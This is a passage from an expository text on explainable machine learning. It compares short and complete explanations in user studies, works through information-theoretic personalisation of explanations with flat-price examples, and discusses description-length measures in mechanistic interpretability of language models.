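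Kulesza and colleagues expected the medium version of the explanation to offer the best balance and the fullest one to overwhelm people. They scored each participant's understanding of the recommender from 0 to 10 by subtracting the number of incorrect statements about it from the number of correct ones. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the fullest explanation, while most people with the medium version scored near the bottom.

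Completeness seems to have improved understanding more than soundness did. People with the two most complete versions named more features that the system used (5.5 on average against 4.3) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3). More of them also understood how the system chose artists. People given a highly sound but incomplete explanation pored over the sample trees, and their scores were among the lowest.

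The single-feature trees show that oversimplifying an explanation can make people distrust it. The participants who saw these trees gave the three lowest trust ratings in the study. One could not understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy "or like, anything else". This participant was right to be suspicious, because the real system did use other features. The group distrusted the explanation as a whole and rated it incomplete as well as inaccurate, although it covered both stages. They still rated the explanations as more worth the effort than did participants whose explanations had medium or low completeness.

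Every participant had a sheet listing every feature the recommender could use, but all of them at some point assumed it had other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One read the sheet several times and then asked whether the computer took lyrics into account. Like the work on absent causes, this suggests that an explanation should also name what the system does not use.

The researchers ran the study as a qualitative one, with four or five people in each group, so its results are only suggestive. The scoring may also favour long explanations somewhat, because someone who has read more true statements about a system has more of them to repeat. This can't fully explain the results, since people with the more complete versions also named fewer false features.

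### Detailed advice for doctors

More detail can also make people trust a system when it is wrong. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, gave clinicians without specialist knowledge of balance disorders up to eight fictional patients each. The clinicians typed the patient's history, symptoms and examination results into a mock-up program, which suggested a diagnosis. The researchers had made half of the suggestions wrong. The program showed four clinicians all the facts about the patient that were associated with the diagnosis, and showed three others only the examination results.

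| | All facts | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Right decisions in total | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Both groups were right a little under 60% of the time, but their errors tended to differ. The clinicians with longer lists accepted more of the program's suggestions, both good and bad. Three of these four clinicians trusted the program more at the end than at the start, compared with only one of the three who had shorter lists. One clinician with a long list said "The system knows more than me" when giving up their own opinion.

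These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. One clinician with the short lists accepted all four wrong suggestions, and one with the long lists accepted only one, so individuals differed more than the groups did. A later study, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), compared four kinds of explanation for clinical advice and likewise found that explanations in general can lead people to rely too much on a system.

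The clinicians' remarks help explain the pattern. Those who saw the short lists assumed that the program had ignored the patient's history and symptoms because the lists didn't mention them, and they trusted the program less as a result. The long lists avoided that impression, but they only repeated what the clinician had just typed in. One clinician complained that the program "just tells me what I know already". The extra lines gave no evidence that the diagnosis was right, but some people found them convincing.

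The clinicians wanted to see the findings that counted against the diagnosis, the other diagnoses the program had considered, and how the disease would produce the symptoms. These additions would have made the explanations even longer. Bussone and colleagues did not test whether they would have helped the clinicians catch the errors, but unlike a list of matching facts, they would have given the clinicians something to check.

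### Why the results differ

The apartment experiments favour the short explanation and the music study favours the full one, but the short explanations were of different kinds. The two-feature formula was a complete and exact account of a small model. It gave the same rounded prices as the longer formula for almost every apartment, so Occam's razor applies, and the shorter formula was indeed better for predicting the output. The shorter music explanations omitted or simplified some of what the recommender did. They did not do as well as the full explanation, so the razor gives no reason to prefer them.

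The tasks also differed in what a person needs to know. To predict an output, a person needs only the rule and the facts of the case, and each additional item is another chance to make an error. To describe how a system works, a person needs to know about its parts. To catch a system's mistake, a person needs to know what the system fails to take into account, such as the number of bedrooms. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the system can omit this information.

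None of these systems was a deep network. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear formula, Kulesza and colleagues used decision trees, and the medical program did not compute anything. Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment on the number of concepts used explanations of real networks and found a similar pattern of times and accuracy, but it left out cases where the explanation was wrong.

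In the alien studies as well, the rules were always right about the system because they defined it. A rule set extracted from a deep network will usually be wrong about some inputs, and about more of them as it gets shorter. A reader's prediction can then be wrong either because the rules are wrong or because the reader misapplies them. With the loan rules, a reader who correctly follows "low income: refuse" predicts the unit correctly for 14 of the 16 possible applicants, or 87.5%. The four-line version is right for all 16, but only if the reader applies it correctly. A reader who misapplies the four-line version more than one time in eight would predict the unit better with the one-line rule, while a more careful reader would do better with all four lines.

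## One prediction explained to two users: a calculation

Readers differ in what they already know as well as in how carefully they read. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, Jung and Nardelli (2020) proposed a formula for choosing the best explanation based on what the user knows. It selects the few features that give that user the most information about a prediction.

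### Measuring what an explanation adds

Imagine a network that predicts the prices of flats. Jung and Nardelli represent what a user knows about a flat by a single number, the summary *u*. It could be a feature that the user has noticed, or the price that the user would guess from a rule of thumb. The explanation, *e*, gives the user the values of a small set of features. Its worth is the conditional mutual information

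*I*(*e*; *ŷ* | *u*)

which is the average amount by which *e* reduces uncertainty about the prediction *ŷ* for someone who already has *u*. The best explanation is the set of at most *s* features for which this amount is largest.

The calculation is simple if the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the prediction and the summary are both weighted sums of features. The information in bits is then

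½ log<sub>2</sub> (variance of *ŷ* given *u* / variance of *ŷ* given *u* and *e*)

The variance here is the average squared error of the user's best guess. Each bit of information divides it by four, which halves the typical error.

The explanation affects only the second variance, so the best explanation is the one that makes it smallest. Finding it is a regression problem. A computer looks for the weights α and β<sub>*i*</sub> that minimise the average of

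(*ŷ* − α*u* − Σ β<sub>*i*</sub>*x<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the features and at most *s* of the β<sub>*i*</sub> may differ from zero. The features with nonzero weights form the explanation. The summary *u* has its own weight but doesn't count towards the limit, so whatever the user already knows is free. LIME has no such term for the user's knowledge.

### Two buyers and one flat

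Suppose the network uses three features of a flat: its floor area *a*, its condition *b* and its view *c*. They are independent of one another, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In units of £10,000 above or below the average price, the prediction is

*ŷ* = 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*

For independent features, the variance of the prediction is the sum of the squared weights, 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. A buyer who knows nothing about the flat faces this full variance, a typical error of about £37,000. For a buyer who already knows the floor area, the variance is 5 and the typical error is about £22,000. The table shows the effect of different explanations for each buyer.

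| Explanation | Variance left for the buyer who knows nothing | Gain in bits | Variance left for the buyer who knows the area | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – | 5 | – |
| Area | 5 | 0.74 | 5 | 0 |
| Condition | 10 | 0.24 | 1 | 1.16 |
| View | 13 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Area and condition | 1 | 1.90 | 1 | 1.16 |

If an explanation can name only one feature, the best choice is the area for the first buyer and the condition for the second. To reduce the variance to 1, the first buyer needs both features, while the second needs only the condition. Prior knowledge therefore shortens the explanation a buyer needs to reach a given precision.

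Knowledge can also change which features are worth mentioning. Suppose a third buyer has only an overall impression of the flat, in which the three features count equally, so that *u* = *a* + *b* + *c*. The buyer's best guess at the price is twice this sum, which gives the condition the right weight, the area too little and the view too much. The remaining variance is 2. Learning the condition would not reduce it, but learning either the area or the view would reduce it to 0.5, a gain of one bit. Although the view has the smallest weight in the network, it is as informative to this buyer as the area.

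The formula doesn't favor either of these two explanations, but a buyer might prefer one. Something similar happens in automated planning, where researchers explain a plan by correcting the user's mistaken picture of the task. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that there can be more than one smallest correction, and that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

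### Knowledge, capacity and purpose

The calculation separates three things that can count as user capabilities under Ras and colleagues' definition. The user's existing knowledge is *u*, and their capacity, the number of features they can handle, is *s*. Their purpose determines how precise their understanding has to be. The next table shows how many features each buyer needs for different levels of precision.

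| Largest acceptable variance | Buyer who knows nothing | Buyer who knows the area |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 |

A casual buyer deciding whether to visit a flat might accept a variance of 5, while an auditor checking the network's valuation might accept none. If the auditor knows the area and the buyer knows nothing about it, the auditor needs two features and the buyer needs one. The auditor's knowledge shortens the explanation they need, but it is still longer than the buyer's because the auditor's purpose is more demanding.

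A user's capacity limits the precision they can reach. If both buyers can handle only one feature, the buyer who knows the area can reach a variance of 1, but the other buyer cannot get below 5. A shorter explanation would not help that buyer with a task that requires more precision. The designer would have to allow more time, find another form of explanation or accept a rougher result.

This is why advice to give experts more detail can be compatible with the finding that knowledge shortens explanations. Experts often have more demanding purposes and more time. We would need to observe them to learn whether they want longer explanations overall.

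How to measure the benefit also depends on the purpose. The buyer who knows the area gains more bits from one well-chosen feature than the buyer who knows nothing (1.16 against 0.74), but the uninformed buyer's typical error falls by more in money terms, about £15,000 against £12,000. Bits measure proportional improvement, which may not be what matters for a particular decision.

If the network overvalues a flat, an explanation that lets the buyer anticipate the inflated price scores well on Jung and Nardelli's measure, whether or not it helps the buyer see that the price is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes. They showed people a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, with 25 people in each group. Half of the answers were wrong.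 People who saw an argument for the answer accepted 66.0% of the answers, while those who saw no explanation accepted 57.3%. People who saw arguments for and against also accepted 57.3%, but they judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 58.3% for the one-sided argument and 53.8% for no explanation. The arguments against made the explanation longer but gave people opposing reasons to weigh.

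### What the formula assumes about the user

To use the formula, a designer has to know *u*. Jung and Nardelli's algorithm requires the user to supply a summary for each example in a set, but their demonstration had no user. It predicted the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from nearby pixels, and they assumed that someone with experience of images would summarise those pixels by their average brightness. Planning researchers face the same difficulty. The basic method in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) assumes that the user's mental model is known exactly in advance, and later versions work with incomplete knowledge or learn from users' feedback.

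We can estimate what people know from their decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six features, then let them revise their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers had made two features unreadable by rescaling them and renaming them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". Some participants also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Others saw these scores with highlights on the features through which the model added information missing from people's unaided estimates. The researchers based the highlights on earlier estimates by other people.

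For the model that used all six features, the highlighted version reduced the average error by 6.94 percentage points, compared with 5.88 for the scores alone and 5.96 for the prediction without any explanation. Taking account of what people already used therefore helped by only about one point, in a task the researchers had designed to leave gaps in people's knowledge. The highlights were based on what people typically missed, rather than on what each participant knew.

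The formula also treats all features as equally intelligible. Jung and Nardelli count the floor area, a pixel and an obscure blood measurement as one place each on the list, whoever the reader is. But a user who sees "Feature X" highlighted may learn that they lack some information without learning what it is. A designer could instead apply a larger penalty to features that take more effort to interpret, as some description-length methods do.

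The limit *s* has to be set separately, as *K* is in LIME, because the formula gives the best list of a given length but doesn't measure when a list is too long for the reader. Learning another feature never reduces the information, so without a limit the best explanation would include every feature that adds any. For the flat, listing all three features would reduce the variance to zero, which is an infinite gain under the formula.

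The calculation also assumes that the user knows how to combine the facts. The regression uses the best possible weights, so the variance of 1 applies to a buyer who knows how much the network adds for floor area and condition. A buyer who learns that the flat is in good condition, but not how much the network adds for that, may guess much worse. The clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study likewise had the facts but wanted to know how those facts supported the diagnosis.

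Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proved in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation that depends only on the features and the prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both. Any benefit to a person with the same information must come from helping them use it. Guo et al. therefore measure an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision.

In one test, a reader had to judge whether a network's training data included toxic comments. The explanation showed between one and five of the network's most important internal features. For an ideal reader, the benefit stopped rising after three. The actual reader was a language model standing in for a person. One or two features did not improve its accuracy, but three, four and five improved it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points respectively. A reader who extracts less from each feature may therefore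 benefit from a longer list, although this still needs testing with people.

### Changing the model to suit the user

Jung and several colleagues later built the user's knowledge into the training of the model itself. In Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, a model is subjectively explainable if a user can anticipate its predictions from *u*. The training procedure minimises

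prediction error + λ × uncertainty about the prediction given *u*

For a model that adds up weighted features, the second term is the average squared difference between the prediction and the best multiple of *u*. The designer chooses λ.

Suppose the correct price of a flat is exactly 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* and the user knows the area. With λ set to 1, training produces the model 3*a* + *b* + 0.5*c*. The variance the user faces falls from 5 to 1.25, but the model's average squared error rises from 0 to 1.25. If the user knows only the view, training produces 1.5*a* + *b* + *c*, and the error is 3.25. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how relevant the user's knowledge is. Zhang and colleagues point out that knowledge closely related to the correct answer can even help with training, as an expert's advice would.

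Predictability alone is a poor goal. In one experiment, a model predicted the day's maximum temperature at a Finnish weather station from the day's minimum. The more subjective explainability the experiment required, the less weight the model gave to the minimum temperature and the larger its errors became. In the limit, the method's equations give a model that predicts the same temperature every day, which anyone can anticipate.

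They also trained decision trees to detect inappropriate tweets for an imagined user whose signal was whether a tweet contained any of the five most frequent words in inappropriate tweets. The trees classified 92.9% of the test tweets correctly. But the researchers constructed the users' signals in both experiments, so neither experiment shows that a real person found the model easier to understand.

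Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, describe a more direct measure, which is the gap between a model's predictions and a particular user's predictions for the same cases. This is the simulation task again, scored separately for each user. They note that a formula for predicting a disease from several measurements may be clear to a medical expert but not to a primary school pupil.

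### Fitting an explanation to a user's beliefs

A single number leaves out much of what a designer might want to know about a reader. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, sort this information into four categories:

- prior knowledge, both of machine learning and of the subject at hand;
- decision information, meaning what the person would use to make the decision themselves;
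- preferences, such as the level of detail and the time they want to spend;
- purpose, such as checking a decision or improving the model.

They expect more complex explanations to suit people with more knowledge, greater cognitive ability and more willingness to make an effort. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because it concerns a different kind of knowledge. A user who already knows a flat's area needs one less item in the explanation, while a user who can read a regression formula can handle more items. An estate agent may have both kinds of knowledge, and the first makes the best explanation shorter while the second makes it longer. Collecting all this information about users also takes effort from them and can intrude on their privacy.

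Schneider and Handali warn that an explanation may become less faithful to the model as it comes closer to the user's prior beliefs. In their example, the original heatmap for a picture of a bird highlights the body, but a person who recognises birds by their heads might receive a version that emphasises the eyes and beak. If the network would not reach the same decision mainly from the head, the personalised heatmap is misleading. When several explanations are equally faithful, choosing the one that matches the user's way of thinking does not reduce faithfulness.

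*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on detecting fake reviews, also warns that an explanation can fail by being faithful but unusable, or by being user-friendly but only weakly connected to what the model did.

Jung and Nardelli's method uses the reader's knowledge in the opposite way, by leaving out what the reader already knows. This can also mislead. The buyer who knows the floor area receives an explanation that mentions only the condition, and might conclude that the condition mattered most, although the area has the larger weight. Adding "besides the floor area, which you already know" would prevent this. The formula assigns this phrase zero bits, but the buyer learns from it that the list is incomplete.

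## Describing a language model in the fewest and simplest parts

Jung and Nardelli's formula chooses from features that already have names, such as floor area. A language model, which predicts the next word in a text, has millions of unnamed weights that researchers can group into parts in endless ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out step by step how a network computes its outputs, therefore have to find the parts before they can explain them. Many look for the grouping that gives the shortest accurate description. Their readers are mostly other researchers, who have time and technical training but still cannot make sense of millions of separate numbers.

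### Rewriting activations with few features

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, each list has 768 numbers. A single activation is hard to interpret because it helps represent many concepts, each of which is spread over many activations.

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that converts this list of 768 activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up a fixed pattern for each active feature, scaled by the feature's strength. Researchers can try to name a feature by looking up the texts on which it is active. During training, a penalty keeps the number of active features low. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) explain in *Interpretability as Compression* that researchers use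 this number as a proxy for interpretability, because people's ratings are slow to collect and a training procedure cannot use them directly.

They proposed choosing between autoencoders by MDL instead. Imagine sending the activations to a friend who already has the autoencoder's patterns. For each active feature, the message must state which one it is and how strong it is. If the dictionary (the full list of features) has *D* entries and each strength takes *B* bits, a token with *L*<sub>0</sub> active features needs at most about

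*L*<sub>0</sub> × (*B* + log<sub>2</sub> *D*)

bits. The table compares three ways to describe GPT-2's activations, with 7 bits for each strength.

| Description | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| A sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257<sup>128</sup> | about 2,006 |

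(The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which is the result of multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way.)

The last row has the fewest active features, but its dictionary merely lists every possible text. A researcher who minimized only the number of active features would end up with this dictionary.

The comparison is slightly too favorable to the autoencoder, which captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact. The friend also needs the patterns, which contain 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The shorter messages save that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. That is very little text for a computer, but a person would have to learn what 25,000 features mean.

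### Why counting active features misleads

Suppose half of all tokens come from French texts, half come from questions, and the two properties are independent. An autoencoder could have one feature for "French" and one for "question", and both would be active in a French question. It could also have three features, "French question", "other French" and "other question", with at most one active at a time. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average. Whether it takes fewer bits depends on how often the two properties occur together.

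| | Average number of active features | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Independent properties, two features | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Independent properties, three features | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| Both properties in 45% of tokens, two features | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Both properties in 45% of tokens, three features | 0.55 | 1.57 |

In the first case, the extra feature adds nothing that the other two could not express together, so including it makes the description longer. In the second, French questions are so common that a separate feature saves bits. Researchers call the division of a broad feature into narrower ones feature splitting. In real language models, they have found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest using description length to decide which splits are worthwhile.

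The two measures also differ on whether a hierarchy of features is simpler. If 20% of tokens concern animals and half of these concern birds, an autoencoder could have separate features for "bird" and "other animal", or it could have a feature for "animal" and a second one, "bird", that can be active only when "animal" is. The hierarchy has more active features (0.3 on average instead of 0.2) but takes slightly fewer bits (0.92 instead of 0.94), because the message needs to encode whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is.

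Ayonrinde and colleagues tested what description length selects in practice by training autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and comparing those with the same reconstruction error. Autoencoders with small dictionaries needed many active features, which looked like dots or small fragments of digits. Those with very large dictionaries needed few, but these looked like whole digits memorised from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description had a dictionary of intermediate size, and its features looked like pen strokes that could be used in several digits. This result is encouraging because people also describe digits in strokes, but it depends on the researchers' own interpretation of the images.

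A short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. To avoid this problem, the 2024 proposal also requires that a reader can understand each feature separately and then add up the meanings. Without this requirement, a reader of the GPT-2 description might have to consider how the 65 active features affect one another in 2,080 possible pairs.

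In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They use "parsimony" only for the first and call it slippery, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity and because a very complex entity counts the same as a very simple one. They prefer description length for autoencoders but say it is still an open question which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability.

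### Splitting the weights instead

An autoencoder describes a network's activations but not the weights that produce them, and some of its features have little effect on the network's output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the weights instead. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split 24 of its weight matrices into rank-one parts.

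A rank-one part is a table in which every entry is a number from one list multiplied by a number from a second list. It measures how well the incoming activations match one pattern, and adds another pattern to the output in proportion to that match. A full table of 768 by 768 weights has 589,824 entries, while a rank-one part of the same size can be described by the 1,536 numbers in its two lists.

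There are countless ways to split a table into such parts. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split that meets four requirements:

- The parts add up to the network's weights. A small leftover part covers any difference.
- The network needs as few parts as possible for any given input.
- For that input, anyone can remove the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much.
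- Each part is simple.

The third requirement is the least obvious. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would class both as unneeded. But removing only one shifts the output by 5, so both count as needed under the third requirement.

The requirement also rules out a trivial split, in which each text in a collection gets its own part that alone reproduces the network's output on that text. Each text would then need only one part, the fewest possible, but the parts would form a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. This split fails the requirement because leaving in some of the parts made for other texts would spoil the output.

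There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the training procedure tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training pushes these estimates as low as it can while preserving the output.

### How much the short description loses

The procedure could use up to 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 of them ever mattered. On average, the model needed 205 parts for each token, or about 2% of those 10,000. The middle column of the table gives the model's average prediction error when it runs with only some of its parts. The last column shows how much of its training computation the original model had used when it reached the same error.

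| Parts in use | Prediction error | Equivalent share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

If an engineer runs only the 205 or so parts needed for each token, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. This description is much shorter than the full set of weights, but it leaves out much of what the later training added. The omission matters more to a reader who wants to understand the finer points of the network's behaviour than to one interested in common behaviour, which a network usually learns early.

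Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, which replace a layer with a wider one that has few active features. With the same number of active parts, their method increased the prediction error less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting the parts. They needed more than one way of counting because a feature in some transcoders acts on several layers, while a rank-one part belongs to a single table. They also note that Occam's razor favours the method with fewer parts only if the parts contain similar amounts of machinery.

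The rank-one parts' advantage depended on how the researchers trained the methods. They trained each method for its own goal, and the goal for the rank-one parts was close to the final test. When they trained and tested all the methods on the same range of goals, the rank-one parts no longer had a clear lead, although the transcoders did worse than the rank-one parts on goals they had not been trained for.

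The method did better at avoiding unnecessary splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half the original number to four times as many, the method used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. The transcoders used nearly every available feature, so the length of their dictionaries depended mostly on the researcher's choice. The number of rank-one parts in use depends more on the network itself.

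### Six parts or 150

One circuit in the paper concerns the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction, using two tests. The lenient test removes all the other parts. In the strict test, a search procedure sets the other parts to whatever strengths damage the prediction most.

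The lenient test left six parts, which are easy to describe. Four carry the information that the princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost". The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely to follow. The strict test left 150 parts, and the researchers did not try to understand them all.

| | 6 parts | 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "her" with only these parts | 0.895 | 1.000 |
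| Probability of "her" with the other parts at damaging strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

With six parts, the prediction is more confident than the original model's. This is a warning sign, because the short account leaves out parts that favour other words, along with the parts that counteract them. Even the 150-part account does not fully pass the strict test.

The six parts resemble what Bassan and colleagues, writing about input features, call a baseline reason, which guarantees the output only when everything else has a fixed value, here zero. The 150 parts are closer to a robust reason. Sober's distinction between silence and denial also applies, because a viewer cannot tell from a diagram with six boxes whether other parts matter.

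The short circuit is still useful. A similar search on "The prince lost his crown" also found six parts, and when the researchers ran the princess sentence with those parts alone, the model predicted "his". They suspect the model predicts a male pronoun by default unless something in the text indicates a woman. The short circuit may be enough for a reader who wants a hypothesis to test, but someone who plans to alter the network also needs to know about the other parts.

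How strict the test should be is unsettled. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the model's predictions diverged moderately from the original's, by 0.83 on a standard measure. After 320 steps, they diverged by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the model to resist such searches better, but not completely, because a long enough search can exploit faint noise in idle parts and so rule out short descriptions that are right for nearly every purpose. They suggest basing the standard on which parts people are likely to remove in practice, and on the texts for which they are likely to remove them.

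The fourth requirement, simplicity, is also unsettled. Limiting each part to rank one restricts its size, but some parts still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming activations matched the part's pattern and another when they matched its opposite. The researchers added a penalty on parts needed for many tokens, which encourages such parts to split, but they do not claim it is the best choice. They write that there is no principled, general way to measure how computationally simple a part is. They add that a short list of the weights in use does not guarantee a short description of the calculation, since even a few parts can interact in complicated ways.

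### A cost for the parts and a cost for the reader

All these methods measure the length of a description without regard to who reads it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that includes the reader. In this framework, a good explanation divides the network into parts that a person can describe one at a time, and the descriptions together account for the whole.

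Gauderis and colleagues start from minimum description length (MDL), which adds the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections it needs. They instead set a minimum level of fidelity and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. They can separate fidelity from complexity because the network is fully known, so a mismatch between the network and the explanation cannot be due to noisy data.

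In the loan example from the first section, MDL's choice between the 40-bit rule, which got 1% of the answers wrong, and the 90-bit rule, which got 0.2% wrong, depended on the number of applications. If a bank requires 99.5% of the answers to be right, only the longer rule qualifies, however many applications there are. If it requires 98%, both qualify and the bank uses the shorter one. The bank has to decide how much accuracy it needs, but it no longer has to give a bit of rule and a bit of correction equal weight.

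An explanation must contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct, within a chosen tolerance, what each part does as well as the final output. Without this minimum, it could describe every part as "a mathematical function", which is true and short but useless.

Complexity then has two components. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to state what each part contains and how the parts connect. It depends only on the network and how it is divided, and a computer can calculate it. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to match the parts to concepts the reader has. It depends on the reader's knowledge and goals, so it is related to the summary *u* in Jung and Nardelli's formula.

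Gauderis and colleagues calculate the representation cost of a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram of the classifier.

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three blocks, with the colour block also connected to the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
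| Three blocks, with the colour block separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Dividing the block adds bits to the diagram but saves more on the weights. Removing the extra connection saves bits on both and leaves one pathway for animals and another for colours, which is easier to explain. The connection can be removed only if the classifier's outputs change by no more than the chosen tolerance.

In this example, the shorter description is also the easier one to interpret, but that need not be so. The parsimony criterion states when a rewriting makes the explanation simpler overall:

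decrease in representation cost ≥ increase in interpretation cost

Suppose rewriting a network saves 400 bits of representation. The new parts are combinations that a specialist has often seen in other networks, so they add only 100 bits of interpretation for the specialist but 700 for a novice, who has to learn each one. The figures in the next table are invented.

| | Specialist, before | Specialist, after | Novice, before | Novice, after |
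|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation cost | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Interpretation cost | 300 | 400 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Total bits | 2,300 | 2,000 | 2,900 | 3,200 |

The rewriting lowers the specialist's total by 300 bits and raises the novice's by 300, although the network and its new description are the same for both. So no single way of dividing the network is simplest for everyone. Teaching the novice the new parts in advance would reduce the bits needed for interpretation and could make the novice's total fall too.

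The criterion is exact, but nobody can yet apply it to real readers. Gauderis and colleagues give no procedure for measuring a particular person's interpretation cost, and they note that most research so far has reduced the representation cost. They prove only that the sum of the two costs is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, so a rewriting that lowers the limit may leave that length unchanged.

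### Do people understand what compresses well?

Reducing the representation cost without knowing the interpretation cost risks raising the interpretation cost by more. The hope that this won't happen is related to a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people, given enough time and aids such as good explanations and external memory, can understand everything important about the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, but they don't argue that it is true or define the class of systems.

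Gauderis and colleagues build on the weak form of the conjecture. A network performs well by exploiting regularities in its task, and people use concepts that reflect regularities in the same world. Compression that keeps the important behaviour removes redundancy and leaves the regularities, so what remains should often match human concepts. This claim goes further than the conjecture, because people might be able to understand most of a network's behaviour after years of study and still find its most compressed description harder to read than a longer one.

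The pen strokes from MNIST are one of several findings that suggest compression and understanding often go together. Another comes from language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared these models with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well, and found that the circuits for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights each had an interpretable role, which was not true of an ordinary model. Both papers studied networks trained to be sparse, so their findings do not show that a network trained in the usual way has a short description.

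The rank-one parts come from an ordinary network. Bushnaq and colleagues tested them by giving another language model several texts that activate the same part, plus one that does not, and asking it to find the odd one out. With the least important activations filtered out, that model did about as well as it did with features from standard transcoders. The researchers also edited the network by hand. They found a part that responds to the first character of emoticons and changed its output pattern so that the network tended to complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked because they had understood the part correctly, although they had chosen a task that looked easy, and a standard training method with 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

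A third kind of evidence comes from mathematical proofs about networks. One way to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy is to run it on every possible input, which is exact but takes an enormous amount of computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that Gross and colleagues (2024) found more efficient proofs with tighter guarantees when they had a faithful account of the network's mechanism. This supports the idea that understanding leads to brevity. The gamble relies on the reverse, that brevity leads to understanding, and the zip file example shows that this does not follow.

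The conjecture could fail if networks rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a network's calculation but which no explanation can make understandable to people. Many of a network's other concepts may be unfamiliar to people but learnable with effort or a good translation. If alien concepts are common, the shortest accurate description of the network will be full of terms nobody can interpret. No one has established how common they are.

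Compression can also make a description harder to understand, because it may save bits by replacing several plain parts with one that has several functions. Lage and colleagues similarly found that using unfamiliar names for groups of conditions in written rules reduced repetition but slowed readers down.

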